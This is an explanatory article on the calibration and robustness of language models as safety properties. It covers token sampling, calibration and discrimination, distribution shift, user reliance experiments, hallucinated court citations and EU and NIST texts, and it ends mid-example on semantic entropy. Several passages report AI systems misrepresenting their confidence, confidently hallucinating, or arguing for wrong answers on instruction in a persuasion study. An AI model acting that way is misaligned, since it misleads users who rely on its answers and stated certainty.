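# Calibration and robustness of generative models as safety properties

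## What do calibration and robustness mean for a generative model?

A generative model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a large amount of data and produces new material of the same kind, such as text, images or a weather forecast. The best-known kind is the language model, which writes the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model is calibrated if its confidence in its claims matches how often they are true, so that about 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are correct. It is robust if it keeps performing well in conditions that differ from those in which its developers trained and tested it. Statisticians developed the idea of calibration for weather forecasters decades before anyone applied it to chatbots, and weather forecasts are still the easiest example to understand. A forecaster states the probability of rain directly, whereas a language model assigns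 probabilities to which piece of text comes next rather than to whether a claim is true.

### How a language model produces text

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of being next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a simplified vocabulary of four words. The model first gives each word a raw score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

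The software writes by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again on the longer text. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. Always choosing the most probable token would remove the randomness, but the text then tends to be generic and repetitive. The common compromise is to adjust the temperature, a number by which the software divides the raw scores before it applies softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At 10 it drops to 0.27, nearly level with the other three words. The words keep the same order of probability at every temperature. A probability taken from a language model therefore depends partly on a setting that its operator can change.

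Developers train a model in two phases. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token at each position in an enormous corpus, most of it from the web. The training algorithm computes a loss for each prediction, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. In the example above, if the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it had continued with "that", the loss would have been 2.53. Pre-training therefore works directly on the probabilities, and the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but has not been specifically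 trained to follow instructions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training it on example instructions paired with good responses, using the same loss as before. They then use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm makes outputs more probable if they earn a reward. Sometimes the reward reflects which of two replies people preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks, for example, whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. These rewards ordinarily depend on what the model wrote and not on how probable the model made it, so post-training affects calibration differently from pre-training.

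### Calibration

The probability of a token is not yet confidence in a claim. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and, as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out, it is unclear how to get from the probabilities of the separate tokens to a confidence in the one answer that all three express. There are several ways to do it. For the definition of calibration, any of them will serve, as long as each claim ends up with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 and someone can establish whether the claim is correct. The model is calibrated if, for every value of *q* that it uses,

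P(correct | confidence = *q*) = *q*.

The vertical bar means "given that". If a model is calibrated, 70% of its claims with confidence 0.7 are correct, and confidence matches accuracy at every other level too. If only 60% of the claims at 0.7 are correct, the model is overconfident at that level.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) explains calibration through a forecaster who gives a probability of rain every day. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast close to 30%, and if forecasts and frequencies agree in the same way at every other probability the forecaster uses. A plot of observed frequency against stated probability then follows the diagonal. If it rained on only 20% of the "30%" days, someone planning a picnic might do best to read this forecaster's 30% as 20%.

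Dawid liked this criterion partly because it does not require anyone to know the "true" probability of rain on a given Tuesday, or even to believe that there is one. This is just as useful for language models. The claim that a treaty dates from 1648 is either true or false, with no chance involved, so a model's 80% confidence in it can only be checked together with other claims held at 80%. Calibration is therefore a property of a collection of claims, and one wrong answer given with high confidence does not show that the model is miscalibrated.

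The same paper includes a theorem about a forecaster who learns each day's weather before forecasting the next, and whose forecasts all follow from one consistent set of probabilities. Such a forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. Dawid saw this as a paradox, because real forecasts are rarely well calibrated and no realistic forecaster would be so sure of them. A forecaster's own opinion of its calibration is therefore poor evidence, and anyone judging it from outside has to check the outcomes.

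### Accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is separate from calibration. A model that gets 30% of questions right is perfectly calibrated if it assigns 30% confidence to every answer, while a model that gets 95% right is overconfident if it assigns 100% confidence to every answer.

Calibration also does not guarantee that the confidences are useful. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100 in some town, and a forecaster says "30%" every morning. The forecasts are calibrated, because it rains on 30% of those days, but they are useless to anyone who already knows the local climate. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, used this case to show that forecasts need a second property besides calibration, which they called refinement. Compare a second forecaster, who says "60%" on 40 of the days, of which 24 are wet, and "10%"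 on the other 60, of which 6 are wet. This forecaster is also calibrated, and helps people decide when to take an umbrella. In DeGroot and Fienberg's terms, the second forecaster is more refined, because one could reproduce the first one's forecasts from the second's by throwing information away, but not the reverse. The most refined forecaster says only 0% or 100% and is always right.

For language models, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is usually called discrimination. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting a tie as half. If we compare wet days with dry days in the same way, the forecaster who always says "30%" scores 0.5, the same as chance, and the second forecaster scores about 0.79. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized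 Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a language model can likewise have no calibration error if it gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, but its confidence then doesn't help find the mistakes.

A model can also have perfect discrimination but poor calibration. Suppose it puts 99% on every correct answer and 95% on every incorrect one. A user who knew where to draw the line could catch every error, but if half the answers are wrong, the stated figures are far too high. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses a pair of small examples like these to show that the two properties are "logically independent", and criticizes earlier work on uncertainty in the meaning of answers for mostly testing discrimination and neglecting calibration. A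 user who only wants to know which answers to check first can manage with discrimination, but would need calibration to act on the number itself.

### Distribution shift

All of these quantities are frequencies, and a frequency depends on which cases one counts. Let *x* be an input, such as a question or a photograph, and *y* the right output for it. The distribution P(*x*, *y*) describes how often each combination of the two occurs. Distribution shift means that this differs between testing and use:

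P_test(*x*, *y*) ≠ P_use(*x*, *y*).

*Shift Happens* (2021) counts any change in this joint distribution as a shift. P(*x*, *y*) equals both P(*x*) times P(*y* | *x*) and P(*y*) times P(*x* | *y*), and the three standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it looks like nothing in the training data. The chapter also describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used samples from university students instead. Telling the two groups apart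 was then almost trivial, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. Real patients would not have differed from healthy people in those ways, and the company had wasted a good deal of money.

In label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes, but each outcome looks the same as before. For example, an illness might become more common. Suppose 90% of people with the illness have a cough, compared with 10% of people without it. When 1% of the population is ill, a person with a cough has about an 8% chance of having the illness. When 10% are ill, the chance is 50%. A doctor who still says 8% is then badly wrong, even though the illness and its symptoms have not changed. Both figures come from Bayes' theorem, which anyone who knows the new prevalence can use to correct the old estimate.

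Concept shift changes the right answer to the same input. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of soft drinks, which are called "soda" in some parts of the United States and "pop" in others. *Shift Happens* describes this kind of shift as hard to adapt to in general, since the relation between input and answer has changed in an unknown way. A language model can face it even when the question stays the same, as when a new statute makes last year's correct answer about tax wrong. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, lists other ways use can differ from testing, including unfamiliar dialects, new software tools and longer documents. Several of these may well occur together, so the three kinds of shift are more useful for working out what has changed than for classifying real cases.

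### Robustness

Following an international technical specification, NIST, the US standards agency, defines a robust system as one that can keep performing at the same level under "a variety of circumstances". Robustness in this sense depends on how much performance changes, not on how good it is. A mediocre model therefore counts as robust if it is equally mediocre everywhere, while an excellent model does not if its performance drops sharply on cartoons.

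A claim of robustness has to specify the variety of conditions it covers, because no model can be robust to every possible shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates this with a classifier that tells cats from dogs. If the pictures stayed the same but everything people used to call a cat was now a dog, and the reverse, nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone, and a classifier that had always been right would now always be wrong. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) similarly argues that, in regulation, the choice of tests, metrics and pass marks must follow the conditions in which a system will operate. It judged the one international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted by then to be highly generic.

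Whether someone chose the inputs to cause a failure also matters. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) separates adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate changes meant to mislead a model, from non-adversarial robustness, which concerns changes without malicious intent, such as sensor noise, bad weather, image compression and the passage of time. Distribution shift can arise in both settings, but they call for different measurements. Under natural shift, average performance over typical new cases is informative because nobody is selecting inputs to make the model fail. A good average offers little reassurance against an attacker, who can send the one input in a million that causes a failure and repeat it for as long as it works. From here on, robustness means robustness to natural shift unless an adversary is mentioned.

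### Calibration on a distribution

The P in the definition of calibration is a probability over some population of cases, so a forecaster can be calibrated on one population and not on another. A forecaster who always says "30%" is calibrated in a town where it rains on 30% of days, but not in a desert where it rains on 5%. Dawid observed that one can also test a forecaster on a selection of days, such as only those that follow a wet day. If wet days come in runs, it will rain on more than 30% of the selected days, so a forecaster who is perfectly calibrated over the whole year will be miscalibrated on them. Similarly, a language model can be calibrated over a mixed set of questions because its overconfidence in medicine cancels its underconfidence in geography, but a hospital that used it for medical questions would get overconfident answers.

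Nakkiran and colleagues attach the same warning to their formal definition, which "depends crucially on the distribution", and they test calibration separately on particular collections of questions, such as trivia and school mathematics. The result can also change with the wording of the prompts, the format of the answers or the scoring rule, all of which Zhao treats as parts of the distribution on which a language model is tested. One can therefore ask whether a model's calibration, like its accuracy, is robust to changes in the distribution, and the definition gives no reason to expect that it will be. A report that a model's confidence is within three percentage points of its accuracy is incomplete unless it also states which questions the testers asked, how they asked them and how they marked the answers.

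## Why do they count as safety properties?

A wrong answer from a model does harm when somebody acts on it. Robustness affects how many answers are wrong, and calibration affects whether people can tell that a particular answer is doubtful before they act on it.

### The decision to act

Suppose that acting on a right answer gains 1 unit, acting on a wrong one loses *L* units, and doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, acting on it gains on average

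*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is above zero only if *p* exceeds the threshold

*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*).

When a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the threshold *t* is 0.5, and it is worthwhile to act on any output that is more likely right than wrong. When a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, *t* is 0.9.

If a user gains 1 unit by acting on a right answer and loses *L* = 9 units by acting on a wrong one, acting is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in a set of answers of which only 70% are right. The user acts on them, expecting to gain 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 units per answer, but the true average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2. If the model had stated 70% confidence, the user would not have acted and would have avoided this expected loss, even though the model was no more accurate.

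Overconfidence harms the user only when it changes their decision, which happens here when *L* lies between about 2.3 and 19, putting the threshold for acting between 0.70 and 0.95. With *L* = 1, the user should act at 70% just as at 95%, and gains 0.4 units per answer either way. With *L* = 30, the threshold is about 0.97, so the user shouldn't act even at 95%. Underconfidence can also lead to a worse decision. If a model is right 95% of the time but states 70%, a user with *L* = 9 passes up 0.5 units per answer, a quarter of the loss from the opposite error.

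A lack of robustness could explain the 70% accuracy. The model may have been right 95% of the time in testing but only 70% of the time in a hospital whose patients differed from the test cases. If it still states 95% confidence there, the user loses the same 2 units per answer, even though the model passed its calibration test. If its confidence falls along with its accuracy, the user stops acting on its answers and loses only the benefit an accurate model would have provided.

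### How people respond to a model's confidence

The calculation assumes a user who sees a number and compares it with a threshold. Chatbots usually give no number, so users have to judge from the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers computed the model's own confidence from its token probabilities, which the participants did not see. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

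The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with discrimination scores of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The participants scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy. Part of that may come from the choice of questions, since the researchers included many on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. The participants' poor discrimination is harder to explain this way. The models' token probabilities carried information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it did not reach the participants.

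In a second experiment, the researchers had the models open their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction. Participants also gave more credence to longer explanations, although length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two agreed. This improved people's calibration and discrimination, but not their own answers to the questions. Few of them knew the subjects, so when they rejected the model's answer they usually had nothing better to put in its place. The experiment also didn't let them decline to answer, which is how the user in the example above avoids the loss.

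People might instead learn from experience how far to trust a model. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments on science and logic questions with two possible answers. In the first, 123 students discussed five questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer. On the first four questions, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. On the fifth, 95% of students switched answers when the assistant had always been right, and 61% still switched when it had always been wrong. The students had little initial confidence on this question, and the researchers put the rate of switching by chance at about 40%.

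When people weren't told the correct answers, the effect of the assistant's track record disappeared. A consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one. An assistant instructed to persuade is a harder test than an ordinary chatbot, but the lack of feedback is realistic because people mostly ask about things they don't know.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people can learn to correct for distorted confidence figures if feedback is immediate. Their 200 participants saw a simulated AI's prediction and its confidence, judged whether the prediction was right, and were immediately shown whether it was. In the first ten trials, participants accepted 62% of the wrong predictions from an overconfident AI, against 48% from one with undistorted confidence. By the last ten of the 50 trials, the figures were 19% and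 18%. Participants could adjust by demanding a higher confidence figure before accepting, because the overconfident AI's figures were consistently too high but still distinguished right from wrong predictions as well as the undistorted ones did. When high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants never learned to adjust.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested real confidence scores by giving 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information, and the rest saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. None of the displays improved participants' accuracy, which was 66% without a display and between 62% and 65% with one. Shading the words increased agreement with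 the model from 67% to 73%. Scoring the steps reduced how often people followed the links supplied with the answer, from 56% to 32% of the time. The researchers deliberately left the scores unadjusted, and suggest that the model's overconfidence may be one reason they didn't help. The results therefore apply to the confidence displays that were readily available, and a well-calibrated display might do better.

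People also under-rely on models. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who learned that an AI was right about 76% of the time had 37.0% accuracy on their own and only 49.8% after seeing its answers, although copying every answer would have given them about 76%.

Even a perfectly calibrated number may not produce the right decision. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed people forecasts of rain or of whether a borrower would repay a loan, and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor event or approve the loan. Calibration alone was not enough to bring their decisions into line with the forecasts, but a further adjustment based on prospect theory helped. The theory holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. In the formula the researchers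 used, a stated 95% carries about as much weight as 86%, so a user who acts only above 90% would refuse a calibrated 95% that was worth acting on. The adjustment compensates by exaggerating the forecast, which makes the stated figure miscalibrated.

Underconfident probabilities can be better for teaching people calibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, then took a test without it. Only those who had seen the AI's original, overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Those who saw probabilities corrected to match the AI's accuracy did not improve, probably because a model that accurate has to be nearly certain most of the time. A developer who tests only the model's calibration therefore cannot assume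 that its users will have good judgement.

### False citations in court

The clearest public record of people acting on false output comes from the courts. Language models sometimes hallucinate, or present a plausible falsehood as fact, and a citation to a nonexistent case looks just like a real one. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, now keeps a database of such incidents. He generally includes one only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, though he also includes some decisions in which AI use was unconfirmed.

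The database held 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from about 712 eleven months earlier (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). The quarterly figures have started to fall, however, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The fourth quarter was little more than half over when Robert reported that figure, and some decisions probably reach the database late, so the latest drop is likely smaller than it looks. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline. He doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem for the courts, given how few cases he has found.

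The consequences of an error vary widely. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, many of whom received only a warning. In April 2026 the Supreme Court of Alabama ordered a penalty of $17,200 and referred the lawyer to the bar. The same month a court in Québec annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist. Tools made for lawyers also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that look up real documents before answering did so at rates of 17% to 33%.

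These numbers show that thousands of people, including trained lawyers with their reputations at stake, submitted false statements that they could have checked. We can't use them to estimate how often legal filings contain hallucinations, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI or how many false citations judges miss. They also don't measure calibration, since the court decisions don't record how confident the models were.

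### What official texts ask for

The European Union's AI Act is the only binding law among the four official texts considered here. Its Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include those used in areas such as recruitment and border control and those built into certain products. These systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and how they measured it, and systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings. The article sets no numerical threshold and does not mention calibration.

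No one has to comply with Article 15 yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems. That regulation entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as education and employment, and August 2, 2028 for those built into products such as lifts or toys.

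The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. It asks for safeguards that are robust to adversarial pressure, such as attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. It also lists hallucination and unreliable performance among the possible sources of risk. Each company decides what level of risk is acceptable and has to leave a margin for uncertainty in its risk assessment, as distinct from the model's uncertainty about its answers.

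NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, treats robustness as part of what makes a system valid and reliable. It recommends that organisations report uncertainty with their test results, but again this is the testers' uncertainty about the system. NIST's companion document on generative AI comes closer to calibration because it lists confidently stated false output as a risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews evidence for governments and imposes no requirements. None of the four texts sets a number for robustness or calibration.

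A good reason not to put a single accuracy figure into law is that the threshold depends on *L*, and a mistake by a film recommender does much less harm than one by a cancer screening system. This argument is weaker for calibration, because it is useful for answers given with 70% confidence to be correct 70% of the time, however harmful a mistake would be. Even so, the tolerable calibration error shrinks as the stakes rise. With *L* = 99, the threshold is 0.99, and a user who acts on a stated confidence of 99.5% when the true figure is 97.5% loses an average of 1.5 units per answer.

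Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, object that European law focuses too much on accuracy and neglects misplaced trust. They argue that a more accurate system can do new harm if it gives people a false sense of certainty and they stop checking. Article 14 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. But the experiments on reliance suggest that awareness is not enough, and overseers would still need some sign of which outputs to doubt.

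### Why calibration is not sufficient

A calibrated model still makes mistakes, and they may fall where they do the most harm. For example, a model might give 100 answers, each with 95% confidence, and get 5 wrong. Ninety of the answers concern routine matters, where a mistake does 1 unit of harm, and ten concern emergencies, where it does 50. If every answer is equally likely to be wrong, the five mistakes do about 30 units of harm on average. If all five fall among the emergencies, they do 250. The model is perfectly calibrated in both cases, because calibration measures how often answers are wrong at a given confidence, regardless of how much harm each mistake does.

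Something similar can happen to a group of people. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about symptoms, always with 80% confidence. It gets 680 of the 800 questions about adults right (85%) and 120 of the 200 about children (60%). That makes 800 out of 1,000, exactly as stated. If a mistake costs 3 units, the threshold is 0.75 and everyone acts. Those asking about adults gain 0.4 units per answer on average, while those asking about children lose 0.6. To rule this out, calibration has to hold within each group *g*:

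P(correct | confidence = *q*, group = *g*) = *q*.

Multicalibration is a version of this condition that covers many overlapping groups. It is much harder to verify than calibration on average. If accuracy is 80%, a tester needs about 250 answers to estimate it to within five percentage points, and needs that many for every group at every level of confidence. Testers also have to think of the right groups, because comparing only men with women would not reveal the problem with children.

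A well-calibrated model may also leave a user with few answers to act on. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence is well calibrated but only partly separates right answers from wrong ones. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to withhold more than half of its correct ones, which gives a company selling it a motive to let the errors through.

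Calibration is different from honesty. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, and honest if its statements match its confidence. A model that is internally 95% confident and writes "95%" is honest about its confidence, but it is miscalibrated if it is right only 70% of the time. A model that has a well-calibrated internal confidence of 70% but writes "95%" is misrepresenting its confidence. Both give the user the same inflated number and do the same harm, but a developer would need to fix the internal confidence in the first case and the way it is reported in the second. The models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments resembled the second case because their token probabilities were more informative than their prose, though nothing in the experiments suggests that they aimed to mislead.

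Users are badly placed to tell an assistant's mistakes from deliberate deception. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had used an assistant that was always wrong rated "it made errors" and "it had instructions to argue for a wrong answer" as almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale), although only the second was true. Calibrated statements also would not guarantee honesty in a wider sense, since a financial chatbot could give accurate probabilities for every claim it made about a fund and never mention the fees.

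### Deciding when to check

The reply to these objections is that calibration lets people or other software decide when to check an answer. It was never meant to make a model safe by itself. Suppose that checking an answer always reveals whether it is right, but reduces the user's gain by *c*. A user who checks first acts only on right answers, and so gains *p* − *c* on average. This is better than doing nothing if *p* is greater than *c*, and better than acting without a check if *p* is less than 1 − *c*/*L*. With *L* = 9 and *c* = 0.2, checking is the best choice for any answer whose probability of being right is between 20% and about 98%. The answers that lost the user 2 units each at the beginning of this section would, with checking, gain the user 0.5 units each on average.

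This works even if the model isn't given *L* or *c*. A student who loses 1 unit from a mistake and half a unit from checking should act on an answer with a calibrated confidence of 70%, whereas a doctor with more to lose should check it. The same arithmetic lends some support to Li and colleagues' worry about accuracy. With *L* = 9 and *c* = 0.2, a model that is right 70% of the time gains its user 0.5 units per answer if the user checks. A more accurate model, right 85% of the time, loses its user 0.5 units per answer if the user trusts its reputation and doesn't check.

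Whether people use confidence in this way is less certain. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants who saw one score for the whole answer reported searching the web more often when the model was wrong (51% of the time) than when it was right (40%). Those who saw no score showed no significant difference. Searching more when the model is wrong is desirable, but it did not make their answers more accurate. The questions were hard, and a search did not reliably settle them. One participant reported checking carefully and being very confident as a result, but got half of the questions wrong.

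The value of calibration also depends on how much time and money a check takes. A lawyer can look up a citation in a free database of court records, so *c* is tiny. With *c* = 0.01 and *L* = 9, it is worth checking anything below 99.9%, which in practice means every citation, whatever the model's confidence. Calibration helps more when each check takes more time or money, as when a hospital must choose which of the scans read by a model a specialist will have time to review.

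## Where does a model's confidence in a claim come from?

To decide whether to check an answer, a user needs to know how likely it is to be true. There are several ways to get this probability from a language model. Some use only the text the model writes, so they work on any chatbot. Others need the token probabilities, which some companies withhold, or the numbers inside the model, which outsiders can read only if the developer has released the model for download.

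### The probability of a sentence

The obvious candidate is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. If *x* is the question and the answer consists of the tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, this is the product

P(*s* | *x*) = P(*s*₁ | *x*) × P(*s*₂ | *x*, *s*₁) × … × P(*s*ₙ | *x*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁).

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, which the model already computed while writing it. But this is the probability of that exact string, and many strings can make the same claim. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The first two answers both mean that the capital of France is Paris, so the model gives that claim a probability of 0.9. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a real case in which the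 question was which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. "Concave" had a likelihood of 0.82 and "Concave lens" one of 0.59, although both are right.

Length lowers the product too. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of five tokens gets 0.59 and an answer of fifty gets 0.005. Longer answers tend to claim more, so some of this drop is justified, but much of it only reflects the number of ways to phrase the same thing. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, P(*s* | *x*)^(1/*n*). Both answers then score 0.9. Kuhn and colleagues note that this has little theoretical justification and amounts to assuming that long and short answers are equally uncertain on average.

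Normalisation can also hide the doubtful part of an answer. Suppose a ten-token sentence gives the year of a treaty. If the token for the year has a probability of 0.3 and the other nine each have 0.9, the normalised score is 0.81, but 0.3 is the relevant figure for the year.

Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems, because the whole answer is a single letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large base models gave well-calibrated probabilities to lettered options. But accuracy and calibration both became considerably worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above".

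### Asking whether the answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues used the same method for open questions. The software samples an answer from the model, shows the model the question again with that answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to (A) is the confidence, which they called P(True). The number of ways to phrase the answer no longer affects the confidence. The method requires access to token probabilities and one more short call to the model.

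Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples from the same task improved its calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer code. The researchers suggest that a model's own answers are harder for it to judge than answers people wrote, because its mistakes are ones it already rates as plausible.

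### Stated numbers and hedging words

A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This verbalized confidence works on any chatbot and adds only a few tokens to the reply.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) blocked and swapped signals inside a model to test whether its stated confidence has much to do with its answer. They found that information about the answer's quality builds up while the model writes the answer. The model stores this information at the first position after the answer and uses it when a prompt asks for a confidence number. The stored signal accounted for much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain.

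Verbalized confidence reflects more than fluency, but it isn't necessarily accurate. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. On the same questions, classifiers that read the models' internal signals had discrimination scores, which measure how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, of 0.6 to 0.8, while the stated confidence was near chance. Much of the information the models had about whether they were right was therefore missing from their stated confidence. These results come from prompts that simply asked for a percentage, and *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) leaves open whether a more structured prompt would do better.

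Larger models also have trouble with calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its true chance of being right.

Stated numbers are also coarse, because models reuse a few values such as 95. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes averaging over the numbers the model could have written, weighted by their token probabilities when these are available. Suppose the model wrote "95", but the first digit had a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, while the 5 was certain. The average is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 85 = 92, while another answer with the same "95"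 might average 94.

A chatbot can also express doubt in words such as "probably" or "I think". Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured this linguistic confidence in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* by having a second model rate how certain each answer sounded, from 0 to 1. In the examples they supplied, an answer beginning "I think" scored 0.8 and a reply of "I don't know" scored 0. The method needs only the answer's text and a call to the second model, but its results depend on how that model rates hedging words, which the researchers checked only in a small experiment. Their prompt also told the models being tested to hedge when unsure, which ordinary users rarely request.

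### Agreement among samples

Confidence can also be measured by how often a model repeats an answer, regardless of what it writes about its own certainty. For example, one can sample ten responses to a question and extract the final answer from each. The confidence in an answer is the share of responses that reach it, so a year that appears in six of the ten gets 0.6. This method needs no special access to the model, but it takes ten times as much computation as a single response. The result also depends on the sampling temperature, because a lower temperature produces more agreement without giving the model any more information. If a question is ambiguous, the responses may disagree because they answer different interpretations of it.

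Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why the share of a base model's samples that give an answer should match the chance that the answer is right. Suppose that on questions where a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Making every wording of that answer slightly less probable on those questions would lower the model's training loss. Pre-training tends to find such easy improvements, so the mismatch should disappear.

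The explanation works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer. That is plausible for a trivia question, but much less so for a multi-step maths problem. The researchers proved part of this argument and conjectured the rest. Their experiments fit the explanation. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, while models that reasoned step by step or had been through post-training were not reliably so.

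### Semantic entropy

Agreement looks at one answer at a time. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, measures how widely all the sampled answers are spread across different meanings. The software first samples several answers. It then groups those that mean the same thing, using another model to test whether each of two answers implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" pass in both directions and go into one group. Finally, it computes the entropy of the groups,

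SE = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of meaning *i*. The original version gets *p*ᵢ by adding up the probabilities of the sentences in the group. A simpler version uses the share of samples in the group, and so needs no token probabilities.

Suppose ten samples fall into three meanings, with 6, 3 and 1 members. Then

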